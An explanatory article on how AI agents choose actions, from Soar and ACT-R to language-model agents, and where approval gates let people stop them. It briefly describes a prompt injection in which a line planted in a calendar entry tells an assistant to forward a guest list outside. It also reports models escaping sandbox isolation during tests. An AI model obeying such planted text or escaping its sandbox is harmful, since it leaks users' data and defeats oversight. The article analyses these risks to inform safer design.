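# How AI agents choose actions, and where people approve them

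## What are internal thoughts, external actions and approval gates?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking a step, looking at the result and choosing the next step. Most steps are *internal actions*, which change only the agent's own state, such as recalling a fact, comparing two plans, or writing a draft and discarding it. A few are *external actions*, which change something outside the agent, such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Action selection* is the process of choosing which step to carry out next.

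For example, a user might ask an office assistant with access to their calendar and email to "move Thursday's meeting to Friday and tell the four attendees." The assistant's internal actions are working out which meeting the user means, recalling who attends it, choosing an hour on Friday and wording the message. Its external actions are changing the calendar entry and sending the messages.

Researchers sometimes call the internal steps thoughts. In an agent that works through language, a thought is text that the program produces on the way to an action, and the term is not a claim about whether the program has experiences. If the assistant has chosen the wrong Thursday meeting, the mistake does almost no harm while it is only part of a plan, but it inconveniences four people once they have rearranged their Friday around it. Even this small job raises the questions of what determines which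 thought the agent carries out, and who can stop it beforehand.

### From chatbot to language agent

A *cognitive architecture* is the part of an agent that stays fixed while its goals and facts change from task to task. It consists of the agent's memory stores, the types of action it can take, its procedure for making decisions, and the way these work together. The term comes from cognitive science, where researchers built such architectures both as theories of the human mind and as working programs. The standard example is Soar, which Allen Newell and John Laird developed with colleagues. Soar keeps a picture of the current situation in one memory store and its rules, facts and past episodes in others.

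Most recent agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. By itself, the model only produces text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question and answer as a degenerate case of an agent, in which the program calls the model once and performs no external action. A plain chatbot is close to this case. If a user asks it to move a meeting, it can write a note to the attendees, but the user still has to send the note and change the calendar. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the chatbots of a couple of years earlier as "simple question-and-answer machines" and contrasts them with products that run code, manage files and work across several applications. Many products that people still call chatbots now do some of this too, so the name doesn't reliably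 indicate whether a product can take external actions.

A *language agent* is a program that reasons by calling a large language model repeatedly in a loop. According to Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, it differs from ordinary text generation because it gets feedback from the environment. The program turns what it observes into text, uses the model's output to determine an action, and includes the result as text in the next call. In each pass through the loop, called a *decision cycle*, the agent observes, considers options, picks one and carries it out. De Macedo (2026) argues in *What makes a harness a harness* that without the loop, the system answers once and stops.

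Language models are stateless, meaning that they retain nothing from one call to the next. The surrounding program therefore has to store anything the assistant will need in a later call, such as what the user wanted. This store is the *working memory*, which holds the information available to the agent in the current step, such as its goals, observations and recent reasoning. Sumers and colleagues distinguish it from the text that the model receives. The program assembles each input from part of the working memory, then splits the model's output into pieces, such as an action's name and its details, and writes them back to the working memory. For the meeting, the working memory would hold the user's request, the calendar entry once the assistant has read it, and the current draft of the message.

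### The four action types of CoALA

Sumers and colleagues propose a framework called CoALA, an abbreviation of their paper's title. They developed it partly because papers on language agents used terms such as "tool use", "grounding" and "actions" differently, which made it hard to compare agents. CoALA sorts an agent's actions into four types according to what they interact with.

*Retrieval* copies information from long-term memory into working memory. Long-term memory may hold past experience, facts about the world, or procedures, including the agent's own code. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps a library of skills it has written as small programs and loads a suitable one when needed for a task. The office assistant might retrieve a note that its user dislikes meetings before ten.

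In *reasoning*, the agent uses the language model to produce new information from what is in working memory, then stores the result there. Summarizing the latest observation, making a plan and criticizing a draft are all examples of reasoning.

When the agent writes to long-term memory instead, CoALA calls the action *learning*. This includes more than retraining the model. For example, an agent called Reflexion reviews its failed attempts and stores its conclusions for later use, such as that a certain kitchen has no dishwasher.

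*Grounding* is the only external type of action. It covers moving a robot, operating a website or other software, and talking to people or other agents. Under CoALA, the user is part of the assistant's environment, so an assistant that replies "Which Thursday meeting do you mean?" has already performed an external action.

Agents need not have all four types of action. SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot, has a fixed list of 551 skills, such as finding an apple or going to the table, and no internal actions. Voyager has all four types. Tree of Thoughts, a method for solving puzzles, uses a great deal of reasoning but has only one external action, submitting the final answer.

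In each decision cycle, the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to plan, then carries out either a grounding action or a learning action. Learning is internal because it writes to the agent's memory, but the agent commits to it much as it commits to sending an email. An internal action can still be unsafe, since "internal" only describes where the action first takes effect. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent add to its own procedures is significantly riskier than letting it record facts or experiences, because new procedures can easily introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions. Recording a wrong fact can also do harm. If the assistant stores the wrong address for one of the attendees, the error has no effect until the next message goes to a stranger.

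### Where the agent ends and its environment begins

A robot's body separates it from its environment, but a digital agent has no body, and Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that its boundary is unclear. They propose defining this boundary by controllability and coupling.

Controllability depends on whether anyone other than the agent can change a resource. Other users may edit the live Wikipedia at any moment, so it belongs to the environment, and consulting it is grounding. An offline copy that only the agent may write to counts as internal memory, so consulting it is retrieval, even though the article and the query could be identical in both cases. Sumers and colleagues treat code the same way. They class running a program in the agent's own virtual environment as reasoning, and running it on an external machine, which may have security weaknesses, as grounding.

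We can also use coupling to decide how many agents there are. Suppose one prompt makes the model propose answers and another makes it evaluate them. If the designer wrote the prompts to depend on each other, they are parts of one agent, but if each is useful without the other, it may be better to call them two agents working together.

Sumers and colleagues treat this as mainly a conceptual question and let practitioners choose whichever framing suits them, provided they use it consistently. That seems right for comparing designs, but it is too relaxed for deciding what a person should approve, because a designer who regards a step as internal has little reason to require approval for it. The code example shows the risk. Engineers confine such runs with a *sandbox*, which limits the files, network addresses and other programs the code can reach. The run is internal only while the sandbox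 works, and sandboxes sometimes fail. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) recounts OpenAI's report that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised other organisations' systems.

In the meeting example, reading the live calendar to find a free hour on Friday is also a borderline step. CoALA classes it as grounding because colleagues can edit the calendar. A simpler test is whether a step changes anything outside the agent, and by that test reading the calendar is not an external action. This test is more useful for deciding what needs approval, since few people want to authorise every calendar check.

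Reading still carries some risk. A query can send out private information, so the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that applications show the user what a tool is about to receive before they send it. The text that the agent reads may also come from an attacker. In *prompt injection*, the agent wrongly treats text in material it reads as an instruction. For example, an attacker might add a line to the description of a Friday appointment telling any assistant to forward the guest list to an outside address. The model receives that line as text alongside the user's request, and if the agent acts on it, a harmless read leads to a harmful external action.

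### Tool calls, harnesses and approval gates

Since the model only produces text, something else has to move the meeting. Suppose the assistant has settled on Friday at eleven. The model then outputs a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function might update calendar entries, and the arguments would identify the entry and give the new time. At this point the meeting is still on Thursday. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. The developer's program performs the operation and returns the result, except for a few tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. The guide gives the example of an email, which a model can describe sending but needs a tool to send.

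The *harness* is the ordinary program around the model. It receives the model's tool calls and runs or refuses them, assembles the model's inputs, stores the conversation and handles failures. De Macedo explains the name with a draft horse, which is strong but can't move a load until straps connect it to a cart and let somebody steer. Some writers use "harness" to mean a whole product, and others use it to mean the test rig that scores a model on a benchmark. Gertler and colleagues' definition excludes both the model and the environment it acts on, so the calendar service in the example is outside the harness.

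The harness affects performance as well as safety. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, although the comparison did not control for computing effort. The harness matters to who can stop an action because it stands between the model's request and the action itself. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) treats the model as untrusted and calls its reply "a request, not a decision".

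An *approval gate* is a point where the harness holds a proposed action until a person or software permits it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists approval gates among the controls that a harness may apply before a tool runs, along with permission checks and argument validation. The software could, for example, apply a rule that lets messages through if every recipient works at the same company. A person who decides is called the *reviewer*. In the meeting example, the reviewer would normally be the user, who sees the new time and the text of the messages and then answers yes or no.

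An instruction telling the model to check with the user before sending anything is not an approval gate, because nothing stops the model from sending if it fails to follow the instruction. De Macedo's definition of a harness requires at least one control that does not depend on the model following its instructions.

Few harnesses need to stop at every step. Gertler and colleagues describe a permission model that sorts actions into those the agent may take automatically, those that need approval and those it may not take at all. In their example, a research agent with a web browser searches and reads freely but needs the user's approval to sign in to a site, upload a file or submit a form. The office assistant could work the same way, reading the calendar and drafting messages without interruption but stopping for approval before it changes the entry.

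The two external actions in the example differ in how easily the user can undo them. The user can move the entry back to Thursday, with some annoyance to anyone who has already made other plans, but can't take back a message that four people have read. An *irreversible action* is one whose effect nobody can undo, or can undo only with great difficulty or expense.

An approval gate is only as effective as the attention of the person approving. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks users before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve. This decline in attention after many requests, most of them harmless, is called *approval fatigue*.

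Researchers can measure reviewers' performance with the *unsafe approval rate*, the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that reviewers approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 40 of them harmful, and a reviewer approves 10 of the harmful ones and all 960 harmless ones. The unsafe approval rate counts only the harmful proposals, so it is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The overall approval rate is 97%, because most of the proposals are harmless. A reviewer who approved everything would have an overall rate of 100%, only slightly higher, but an unsafe approval rate of 100% instead of 25%.

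## How did rule-based architectures choose what to do next?

A *production rule* pairs a condition with an action that a program may take when the condition holds. Cognitive architectures such as Soar store an agent's skills as rules of this kind. Sumers and colleagues illustrate the idea with a thermostat that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. It has four rules, with temperatures in Fahrenheit:

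- If the temperature is above 70° and below 72°, stop.
- If the temperature is below 32°, call for repairs and turn on the electric heater.
- If the temperature is below 70° and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
- If the temperature is above 72° and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

Suppose the house is at 20° and the furnace is off. The repair rule and the rule for turning on the furnace both match, and the rules don't specify which runs first. At 75° with the furnace off, no rule matches. That gap is harmless in a thermostat, but a program with thousands of rules needs a policy for when several rules match and for when none do.

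The simplest policy is to try rules in a fixed order. Markov algorithms, which date from 1954, rewrite strings of symbols this way, starting from the top of the list and applying the first rule that matches. Consider a thermostat whose first matching rule below 32° is to call for repairs and turn on an electric heater. It would call for repairs on every pass and wouldn't turn on the furnace until the heater had warmed the house to 32°. A fixed order always produces a choice, but the designer has to foresee every combination of matching rules to be sure the choice is sensible.

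### Soar's decision cycle

In Soar, rules contribute knowledge to a decision rather than competing with each other (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*). Soar chooses between *operators*, which can be internal actions, such as adding two numbers, or external ones, such as driving a robot forward. Separate rules propose an operator, evaluate it and apply it.

Each decision cycle begins with an input phase, in which Soar adds new data from the agent's sensors and long-term memories to working memory. In the elaboration phase, all the rules that match this information fire in parallel. Some rules draw simple conclusions, such as that an object within eight inches is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators. If a robot's goal is to pick up an object it can see but can't yet reach, and the way is clear, a rule proposes moving forward. Evaluation rules then compare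 the proposals by creating *preferences*, which are records such as that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject an operator.

Proposals and preferences last only as long as the conditions that produced them. If somebody steps in front of the robot, Soar withdraws the proposal to move forward. The phase ends when no further rules fire or retract.

Next, a fixed decision procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator. In the application phase, the rules for that operator carry it out by changing working memory or by writing a command to the motor buffer, the part of working memory that connects to the agent's body. Soar reruns the decision procedure after each wave of these rules and drops the operator if it is no longer the best choice. Soar sends the command to the motors only in the output phase.

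The Soar manual describes the decision procedure as a series of filters. Suppose the office assistant is a Soar agent choosing a new hour for the meeting on Friday, and its rules have proposed nine, eleven, two and four o'clock. Its evaluation rules reject nine because the user dislikes meetings before ten, rank eleven above two, and mark four as worst, which makes it a last resort. The procedure first checks whether any rule has marked an option as required. None has, so it collects the four candidates and removes nine. It then removes two, because eleven is better, and finally four, because another option remains, which leaves eleven as the new time.

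The order of these filters matters to anyone who wants to forbid an action. Soar's *reject* and *prohibit* preferences both normally remove a candidate. However, Soar checks for required operators first, and only prohibit preferences count in that check. If one rule requires an operator and another rejects it, Soar still selects the operator. If the second rule prohibits it, Soar selects nothing and reports a failure. A reject preference against emailing strangers would therefore not stop the assistant if another rule required the email.

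Soar can also learn numerical preferences from rewards, but it uses them only when the other preferences don't determine a choice. Laird sees a safety advantage in this, because a designer can write rules that always steer a robot away from collisions and leave the cases those rules don't cover to learning.

### Impasses and subgoals

If no rule had ranked eleven above two, the procedure would have ended with two candidates and no way to choose between them. In Soar, this is a tie, one kind of *impasse*, in which the agent lacks the knowledge to continue. An impasse also arises when no rule proposes anything, when preferences contradict each other, or when Soar has selected an operator but no rule can apply it immediately.

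Soar treats options as equal, or "indifferent", only if the program marks them that way. In the Soar manual's main example, three blocks lie on a table and the agent has six possible first moves. The example program marks the moves as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. Without those marks, no rule would compare the six moves, and the resulting tie would produce an impasse.

When an impasse occurs, Soar creates a *substate*, a separate workspace linked to the original problem, with the subgoal of supplying the missing knowledge. The agent runs the same cycle in the substate, using separate proposals and preferences. In Laird's example, a robot must reach a distant room but has no rule for choosing between the adjacent ones. In the substate, the robot can simulate each move and compare how close it would end up to the destination, or keep simulating until it finds a complete route.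 This produces a new preference in the original state, which breaks the tie.

A substate can also reach an impasse, so the agent may have a stack of substates. Working through them takes time, and a designer can have the agent track the time and accept a poorer choice, or even a random one, when time is short. A change in the world can also make the deliberation unnecessary. If the agent is considering which of several blocks to move and a person takes away all but one, Soar selects the remaining option and discards the substate.

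Substates also let the agent break a large action into smaller ones. If Soar selects an operator for fetching an object and no rule implements it directly, rules in the substate can propose finding the object, going to it and picking it up. Motor commands must go through the *topstate*, the state in which the agent began, however many substates there are. Laird explains that this lets reasoning in the topstate monitor all interaction with the outside world. A check there would cover every external action.

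After a substate produces a result, Soar usually turns the work into a new rule, a process called *chunking*. It traces which facts in the original state the result depended on, makes them the rule's conditions, and makes the result its action. The next time those facts hold, the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs. This makes the agent faster, but an observer no longer has any deliberation to follow. The new rule is readable, though someone would have to inspect it separately to find out whether the original reasoning was sound.

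### ACT-R's choice by utility

John Anderson and colleagues developed ACT-R at about the same time as Soar, mainly to model human behaviour, including errors. According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), a central difference is that Soar chooses an operator assembled from several rules, whereas ACT-R chooses and fires a single rule. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of buffers that hold items such as the current goal and the last fact retrieved. Rules that match the buffers' contents compete to be selected. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), the winning rule can change a buffer, request an operation from another module or start an action.

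The competition depends on each rule's *utility*. Older versions of ACT-R calculated this as PG − C, where P is the estimated probability of reaching the goal if the rule fires, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost. Both G and C are measured in time. If a goal is worth 20 seconds, a rule with a 50% chance of success and an expected cost of 5 seconds has a utility of 5. A rule with a 40% chance and an expected cost of 4 seconds has a utility of 4.

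ACT-R then adds random noise to the utility of each matching rule and fires the rule with the highest total. The probability that rule i wins is approximately:

P(i) = e^(Uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ e^(Uⱼ/t)

Here Uᵢ is the utility of rule i, the sum runs over all matching rules, and t is the temperature, which rises with noise. Language models use the same formula, known as softmax, to choose their next piece of text. Sumers and colleagues describe language models as probabilistic production systems.

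When two rules compete at a given temperature, the probability of choosing each depends only on the difference between their utilities. If the utilities are 5 and 4, the agent chooses the first rule with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/t)) at temperature t, which is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. The agent can therefore act differently in two identical situations, so seeing it behave well once is weaker evidence that it will do so again than the unchanged rules might suggest.

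The noise also makes learning possible. *simple utility learning*, a project page about versions of ACT-R in the programming language Python, explains that noise controls how often the agent tries something other than the rule with the highest utility. The page mentions several learning algorithms, all of which adjust a rule's utility according to how often the rule leads to a reward and how long the reward takes to arrive. ACT-R's usual formula is:

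U(new) = U(old) + α(R − U(old))

R is the reward minus the time between the rule's firing and the reward, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the rule with a utility of 4 fires and a reward of 10 follows two seconds later, so R is 8. With a learning rate of 0.2, the rule's utility rises to 4.8. At a temperature of 1, the other rule's chance of being chosen the next time the two compete falls from 73% to 55%. As Laird notes, the update applies to every rule that has fired since the last reward. A rule that didn't contribute to a success can therefore gain utility along with those that did.

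Soar's preferences can express more than these numbers can. A preference can make an option the default, rule it out or rank it above a particular alternative, and the rule that created the preference contains the conditions for creating it. A utility of 4.8 summarises past rewards but doesn't record the reasons for them. Both architectures also keep such values where the agent's own rules can't read or change them.

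### Choosing without central deliberation

Rodney Brooks designed the Subsumption architecture for mobile robots in the 1980s. It controls a robot through layers that run at the same time and connect sensors to motors. One layer might keep the robot away from obstacles while another makes it explore. A higher layer can override the output of a lower one. The designer decides in advance how the layers interact, so the program never collects and compares options.

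Pattie Maes proposed a more flexible arrangement in 1989. In her design, each possible action is a node in a network with a level of activation. The current situation adds activation to actions whose conditions it satisfies, and the agent's goals add activation to actions that would achieve them. Activation also spreads from an action to others that would make it possible, and conflicting actions reduce each other's activation. The agent carries out an action when its conditions hold and its activation is high enough. This can produce a sensible sequence of steps without an explicit plan.

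*Winner-take-all* selection works similarly in networks of artificial neurons. The network amplifies the strongest set of inputs and suppresses the rest until one option remains. Scientists believe that circuits in the cerebral cortex do something like this, so the method is popular in computational models of the brain.

In an architecture called LIDA, processes compete for attention. LIDA implements global workspace theory, which describes the nervous system as many specialised processes running in parallel. Coalitions of these processes compete for a shared workspace, and the system broadcasts the winning coalition's contents to all the other processes. LIDA also chooses its actions through competition, so information that isn't broadcast may have little chance to affect which action is chosen.

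These designs leave less for an outsider to approve. A Subsumption robot has no list of rejected alternatives to review, and the only obvious place to hold an action is just before the command reaches the motors. Holding it there could be dangerous, because designers often use reactive behaviour for emergencies such as avoiding a collision, and the robot would probably hit something while it waited for permission.

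### How common each mechanism is

*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) covers 84 of an estimated 300 architectures, selected for having a working implementation and at least one practical application. It mainly distinguishes planning, in which the agent works out a sequence of steps before carrying it out, from *dynamic action selection*, in which the agent picks the best single action from what it knows at the time. It places reactive actions in neither category because they bypass the selection process.

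The survey also sorts architectures by how they represent knowledge. Symbolic architectures manipulate explicit symbols, often with if-then rules, emergent ones rely on networks of simple units, and hybrid ones combine the two. For most mechanisms, the survey describes how common they are in words rather than numbers. The counts below include only the architectures that its discussion names under each mechanism, so they are rough guides rather than full totals.

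| Mechanism | How the agent settles its next step | How common it is | Architectures named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Works out a sequence of steps in advance | More common in symbolic architectures; only two rely on classical planning alone | 11 |
| Reactive action | Responds at once, without reasoning | Purely reactive systems are rare | 6 |
| Winner-take-all and similar competition | The strongest option suppresses the others | Common in emergent architectures | 10 |
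| Probabilistic selection | Draws an option at random, with unequal chances | Common | 7 |
| Finite-state machine | Follows a fixed chart of states and transitions | Frequent for sequences of movements | 5 |
| Predefined order | Gives some behaviours or advisers priority over others | No frequency given | 3 |

The rows overlap because most architectures combine several mechanisms. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list Soar under planning, for example, because it breaks goals into subgoals, but its decision procedure also picks one operator at a time. Their survey suggests that designers seldom relied on planning or reacting alone. Designers usually added dynamic selection to a planner so that the agent could adapt when its surroundings changed.

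According to the survey, an agent may select an action for its relevance, meaning how well its conditions fit the situation, or for its utility, meaning how much it should contribute to the goal. Utility more often involves learning, and the survey names 15 architectures that adjust it based on past performance. Simulated emotions, drives and personality traits can also bias the choice. For example, CoJACK is a belief-desire-intention agent, which selects stored plans to suit its goals and its beliefs about the world. A high fear value lowers the utility of plans that confront a threat, and a high morale value raises it. A reviewer who saw only the available plans and the situation would miss part of the reason for CoJACK's choice.

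### What an outside reviewer could see

Of these designs, Soar gives a reviewer the most information about a pending choice. When the elaboration phase ends in the meeting example, working memory contains all four proposed hours, and preference memory contains the grounds for ranking them. Soar hasn't yet selected an operator or sent a command. A surrounding program could pause the agent there, show the user the options and let the user add a preference. It could also hold the motor command in the application phase, after Soar has made its choice but before the choice affects anything outside the agent.

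Pausing for approval at every choice would be impractical. Laird says an agent needs a cycle time of about 50 milliseconds to respond in real time, and Soar achieves this even with millions of items in memory. At that speed, it can make up to 20 decisions a second, most of which may be internal. It would be reasonable to show a reviewer only the decisions that produce an external command.

Soar reaches an impasse when its knowledge is missing or conflicting, and the resulting substate can include an exchange with a person. But impasses don't depend on whether an action is dangerous, so asking a person only at an impasse would miss some harmful actions. If the assistant's rules identify the wrong Thursday meeting without any conflict, no impasse occurs and the assistant sends the messages.

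Readable rules take a lot of work, because somebody usually has to write them. According to Sumers and colleagues, cognitive architectures lost popularity in AI because they work only in domains that a designer can describe in logical terms and because they need many rules in advance. TacAir-Soar, which flew simulated military aircraft in training exercises in the 1990s, has more than 8,000 rules. Chunking adds rules, but it builds them from the agent's existing knowledge.

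Researchers have tried to get this knowledge from people in other ways. Rosie, a Soar agent that learns from spoken or written instruction, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, but Laird acknowledges that it needs close guidance from a person to get far. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn plain-language descriptions into Soar rules. One example is a puzzle whose operators are fill, empty and pour. This could save much of the work of writing rules, but someone still has to check that the rules express what the designer meant.

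Office work is harder to cover with rules than a puzzle with three operators. Laird says Soar lacks commonsense knowledge, and even Rosie can't process unrestricted language. An assistant could act on "Friday works better for everyone, can you sort it out?" only if its designers had anticipated that a user might ask to move a meeting this way.

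## How does a language-model agent choose which thought to act on?

A language model can usually work out what "Friday works better for everyone, can you sort it out?" is asking for, although nobody has written a rule for it. Sumers and colleagues connect such models to the older architectures by treating the model as a vast store of rules. A production rule can rewrite one string of text as another. If X is the *prompt*, the text that the model receives, and Y is a possible continuation, then each thing the model might write corresponds to a rule:

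X → X Y

The rule keeps the prompt X and adds a continuation Y to the end. Many continuations are possible, and the model gives each a probability, P(Y | X). Soar and ACT-R need a separate procedure to choose between rules, but a language model makes this choice by *sampling*, which means drawing one continuation at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose the office assistant has written "The best hour on Friday is", and the model gives "eleven" a probability of 0.6, "two" 0.3 and all other continuations a combined 0.1. In ten identical runs, the assistant would choose two o'clock about three times. A designer can have the program always take the most likely continuation, which removes most of the variation but doesn't make the reasons for the preference any easier to find. Someone could read the rule in Soar that ranked eleven above two, but the model's preference comes from billions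 of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Sumers and colleagues consider this the model's main disadvantage.

The designer can also change how likely each output is by changing the text given to the model. Sumers and colleagues describe prompting methods as sequences of rewrites of this text. In self-critique, for example, the program starts with a question and has the model add an answer, then a criticism of that answer, and finally a new answer. Because the criticism is now part of the text, it affects which new answer the model is likely to give.

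The model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It doesn't compare whole continuations with each other, as the analogy might suggest. The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Once the assistant has written "I'll move the budget meeting", everything after that builds on this opening, even if another opening would have led to a better plan.

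A language model can't necessarily manage a set of explicit rules. In *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI*, Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write a rule for choosing bus routes in snow and heavy traffic, for use in the cognitive architecture ACT-R. The rule captured the intention but had some redundant entries. They judged that models of that time couldn't resolve conflicts between such rules by themselves and would still need the architecture's own engine.

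### The stages of a decision

In CoALA, ordinary program code determines when the agent calls the model and what happens to the output. Each decision cycle begins with planning, which has up to three stages. The agent first proposes one or more actions, usually by sampling them from the model, though it can list every action if there are few. It then evaluates the proposals with hand-written rules, the model's probabilities, a learned estimate or further reasoning by the model, which may include predicting each action's result. Finally, it selects one. The agent then executes that action, observes the result and starts the cycle again.

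The selection stage can work in several ways. Suppose the assistant has proposed eleven, two and four o'clock and the model has scored them 8, 6 and 3 out of 10. With *argmax*, the agent always picks the hour with the highest score, eleven. With softmax, the formula that ACT-R uses, a temperature of 2 gives the three hours probabilities of about 69%, 25% and 6%. With a majority vote, the program asks the model several times which hour is best and takes the most frequent reply. The agent can also reject every candidate and return to the proposal stage, for example if the designer requires a score of at least 9.

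Few early language agents had all of these stages. Sumers and colleagues found that most work was "still confined to proposing (or directly generating) a single action". Four designs from 2022 and 2023 show the effect of adding or removing a stage. They are obsolete as products, but later agents reuse their parts.

### SayCan: scoring every skill

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, wanted a robot to act on requests such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the robot can't operate one. Their program, SayCan, therefore doesn't let the model write freely. It calculates a score for every skill on its fixed list:

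score = P(the skill is the right next step) × P(the skill will succeed here)

The first factor is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description as the next line of a plan. The second is a learned estimate, based on the robot's current camera view, of the chance that the skill will succeed. If no sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" might get a probability of 0.5 from the language model but only a 0.2 chance of success, for a score of 0.10. "Find a sponge" might get 0.3 from the model and a 0.9 chance of success, for a score of 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan then adds that step to the prompt and scores the whole list again, repeating until "done" scores highest.

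The robot learned the second factor by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program's behaviour according to rewards. An attempt earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. Human raters judged success from videos, and at least two of three had to agree. In tests on 101 tasks in a real kitchen, including this factor nearly doubled performance.

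Evaluation helped here because the model had no information about the room and the second factor supplied it. An office assistant would gain much less. Sending an email almost always succeeds, whether or not the recipient is right, so the second factor would be close to 1 and the model's preference alone would determine the choice. Neither factor measures harm, and the formula assumes that a failed skill simply makes no progress. That assumption is fair for a sponge out of reach but too optimistic for a glass that the robot knocks off the counter.

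### ReAct: one thought, one proposal

ReAct, also from 2022, has the simplest cycle of the four. The model writes some short reasoning about the situation and then a single action. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, and the model reasons again. Sumers and colleagues describe ReAct as having no evaluation or selection stage. If the thought is "The user means the budget meeting, and eleven is free", the next action is to move the meeting to eleven.

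The reasoning can still improve the action, because the thought is already part of X when the model writes the action. The results of earlier actions also correct later thoughts. But the program never has two proposals to compare. If the thought names the wrong meeting, only the next observation can reveal the mistake, after the program has already moved that meeting.

### Tree of Thoughts: searching before answering

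*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that explores several lines of reasoning before committing to one. Its best-known test is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution consists of three thoughts, each an equation: 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24.

At each step, the program has the model propose several equations, then prompts it three times for each one to rate whether the remaining numbers are sure, likely or impossible to reach 24. The program keeps the five most promising partial solutions, extends each of them and repeats the process. For other kinds of problems, it can follow one line of reasoning until the model rates it hopeless, then return to an earlier point. If partial answers are hard to score separately, as with plans for a piece of writing, the model can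 compare them and vote.

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 7.3% |
| Write out the steps, then answer | 4.0% |
| Majority answer from 100 written-out attempts | 9.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one partial solution | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

The low score for writing out the steps fits the earlier point about openings, since about 60% of those attempts had already failed after the first equation, or roughly three words. Even with 100 such attempts per game, only 49% of games had at least one correct answer. The program reached 45% while keeping only one candidate at each step, so more than half of the improvement came from comparing candidates for the next step.

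This search took about 280 model calls for one small puzzle, four for each of about 70 partial solutions, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Later methods search more efficiently. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports solving 81% of games with 15.3 thousand tokens, fewer than Tree of Thoughts used in its comparison, even after taking the better of two runs.

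The Game of 24 is also unusually suitable for search because partial solutions are easy to check and abandoning one has no effect outside the program. Tree of Thoughts can backtrack because everything it explores before its final answer is an internal action. An assistant could search through drafts of the message to the four attendees in the same way, but it couldn't send one and then backtrack.

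### Lyfe Agents: holding to a choice

The three designs so far choose again at every step. The agents in *Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023) choose less often. They are characters in a virtual town who talk to each other and to human players in real time, so slow and costly model calls are a problem. A part of the program called the cognitive controller uses the model to pick an *option*, such as talking or reflecting, together with a subgoal. The agent stays with that option until a simple check that doesn't use the language model ends it, for example when a time limit passes or the conversation becomes repetitive. While the agent is talking, the model chooses only what to say next.

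To see what this contributed, Kaiya and colleagues removed it and had the agent choose both an option and an action at every step. Conversations then lasted 23.8 seconds on average, compared with 70.3 seconds for the full design. These averages come from four and nine measurements, so the exact ratio is uncertain, and a longer conversation isn't necessarily better. In a murder mystery where a police officer character had to identify the killer, choosing an option at every step made each step considerably more expensive and didn't improve the officer's success rate.

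Choosing more often therefore does not always lead to better choices, but an agent that keeps to one option may continue with it after circumstances change. Soar drops an operator when another becomes preferable, whereas a Lyfe agent continues until one of its checks ends the option. An assistant that had committed to "notify the attendees" could keep sending messages after someone replied that Friday was a public holiday, unless its designer had included a check for that.

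### Choosing inside a single generation

Tree of Thoughts compensated for models' limited training in exploring alternatives. Since then, developers have trained models to do much of that exploration themselves. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described one such method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained an early version of the model on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. It rewarded correct final answers and a format that separated the reasoning from the answer, but didn't prescribe the steps. As training continued, the model reasoned at greater length and began to recheck its work and try other approaches. The same year, OpenAI reported that it had used reinforcement learning to train its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about when and how to use tools.

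An agent built on such a model can weigh most of its options inside one *generation*, the text that the model produces in a single call. For the meeting, the model might write that two o'clock clashes with a client call, propose four, add that one attendee leaves early on Fridays, return to eleven and check the date. It then emits a tool call to update the calendar. The text may contain CoALA's proposal, evaluation and selection stages, but as passages of prose in no fixed order. No program code runs between these passages, so the harness has no opportunity to inspect or stop anything until the tool call.

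From the harness's side, this looks like ReAct again, with some reasoning followed by one proposed action. But the reasoning may be thousands of words long and contain its own search. The designer has less control over that search than over Tree of Thoughts, where a program can guarantee that the model scores five candidates three times each. With a prompt, the designer can only request something similar. The harness also may not receive the full reasoning. For example, OpenAI gave users of o1, its first reasoning model, a summary instead of the original text.

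The outer loop remains. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) still describes most language agents as a model inside a decision procedure written in code, with memory and tools around the model. However, the code's share of the decision has changed.

### Moving selection back into code

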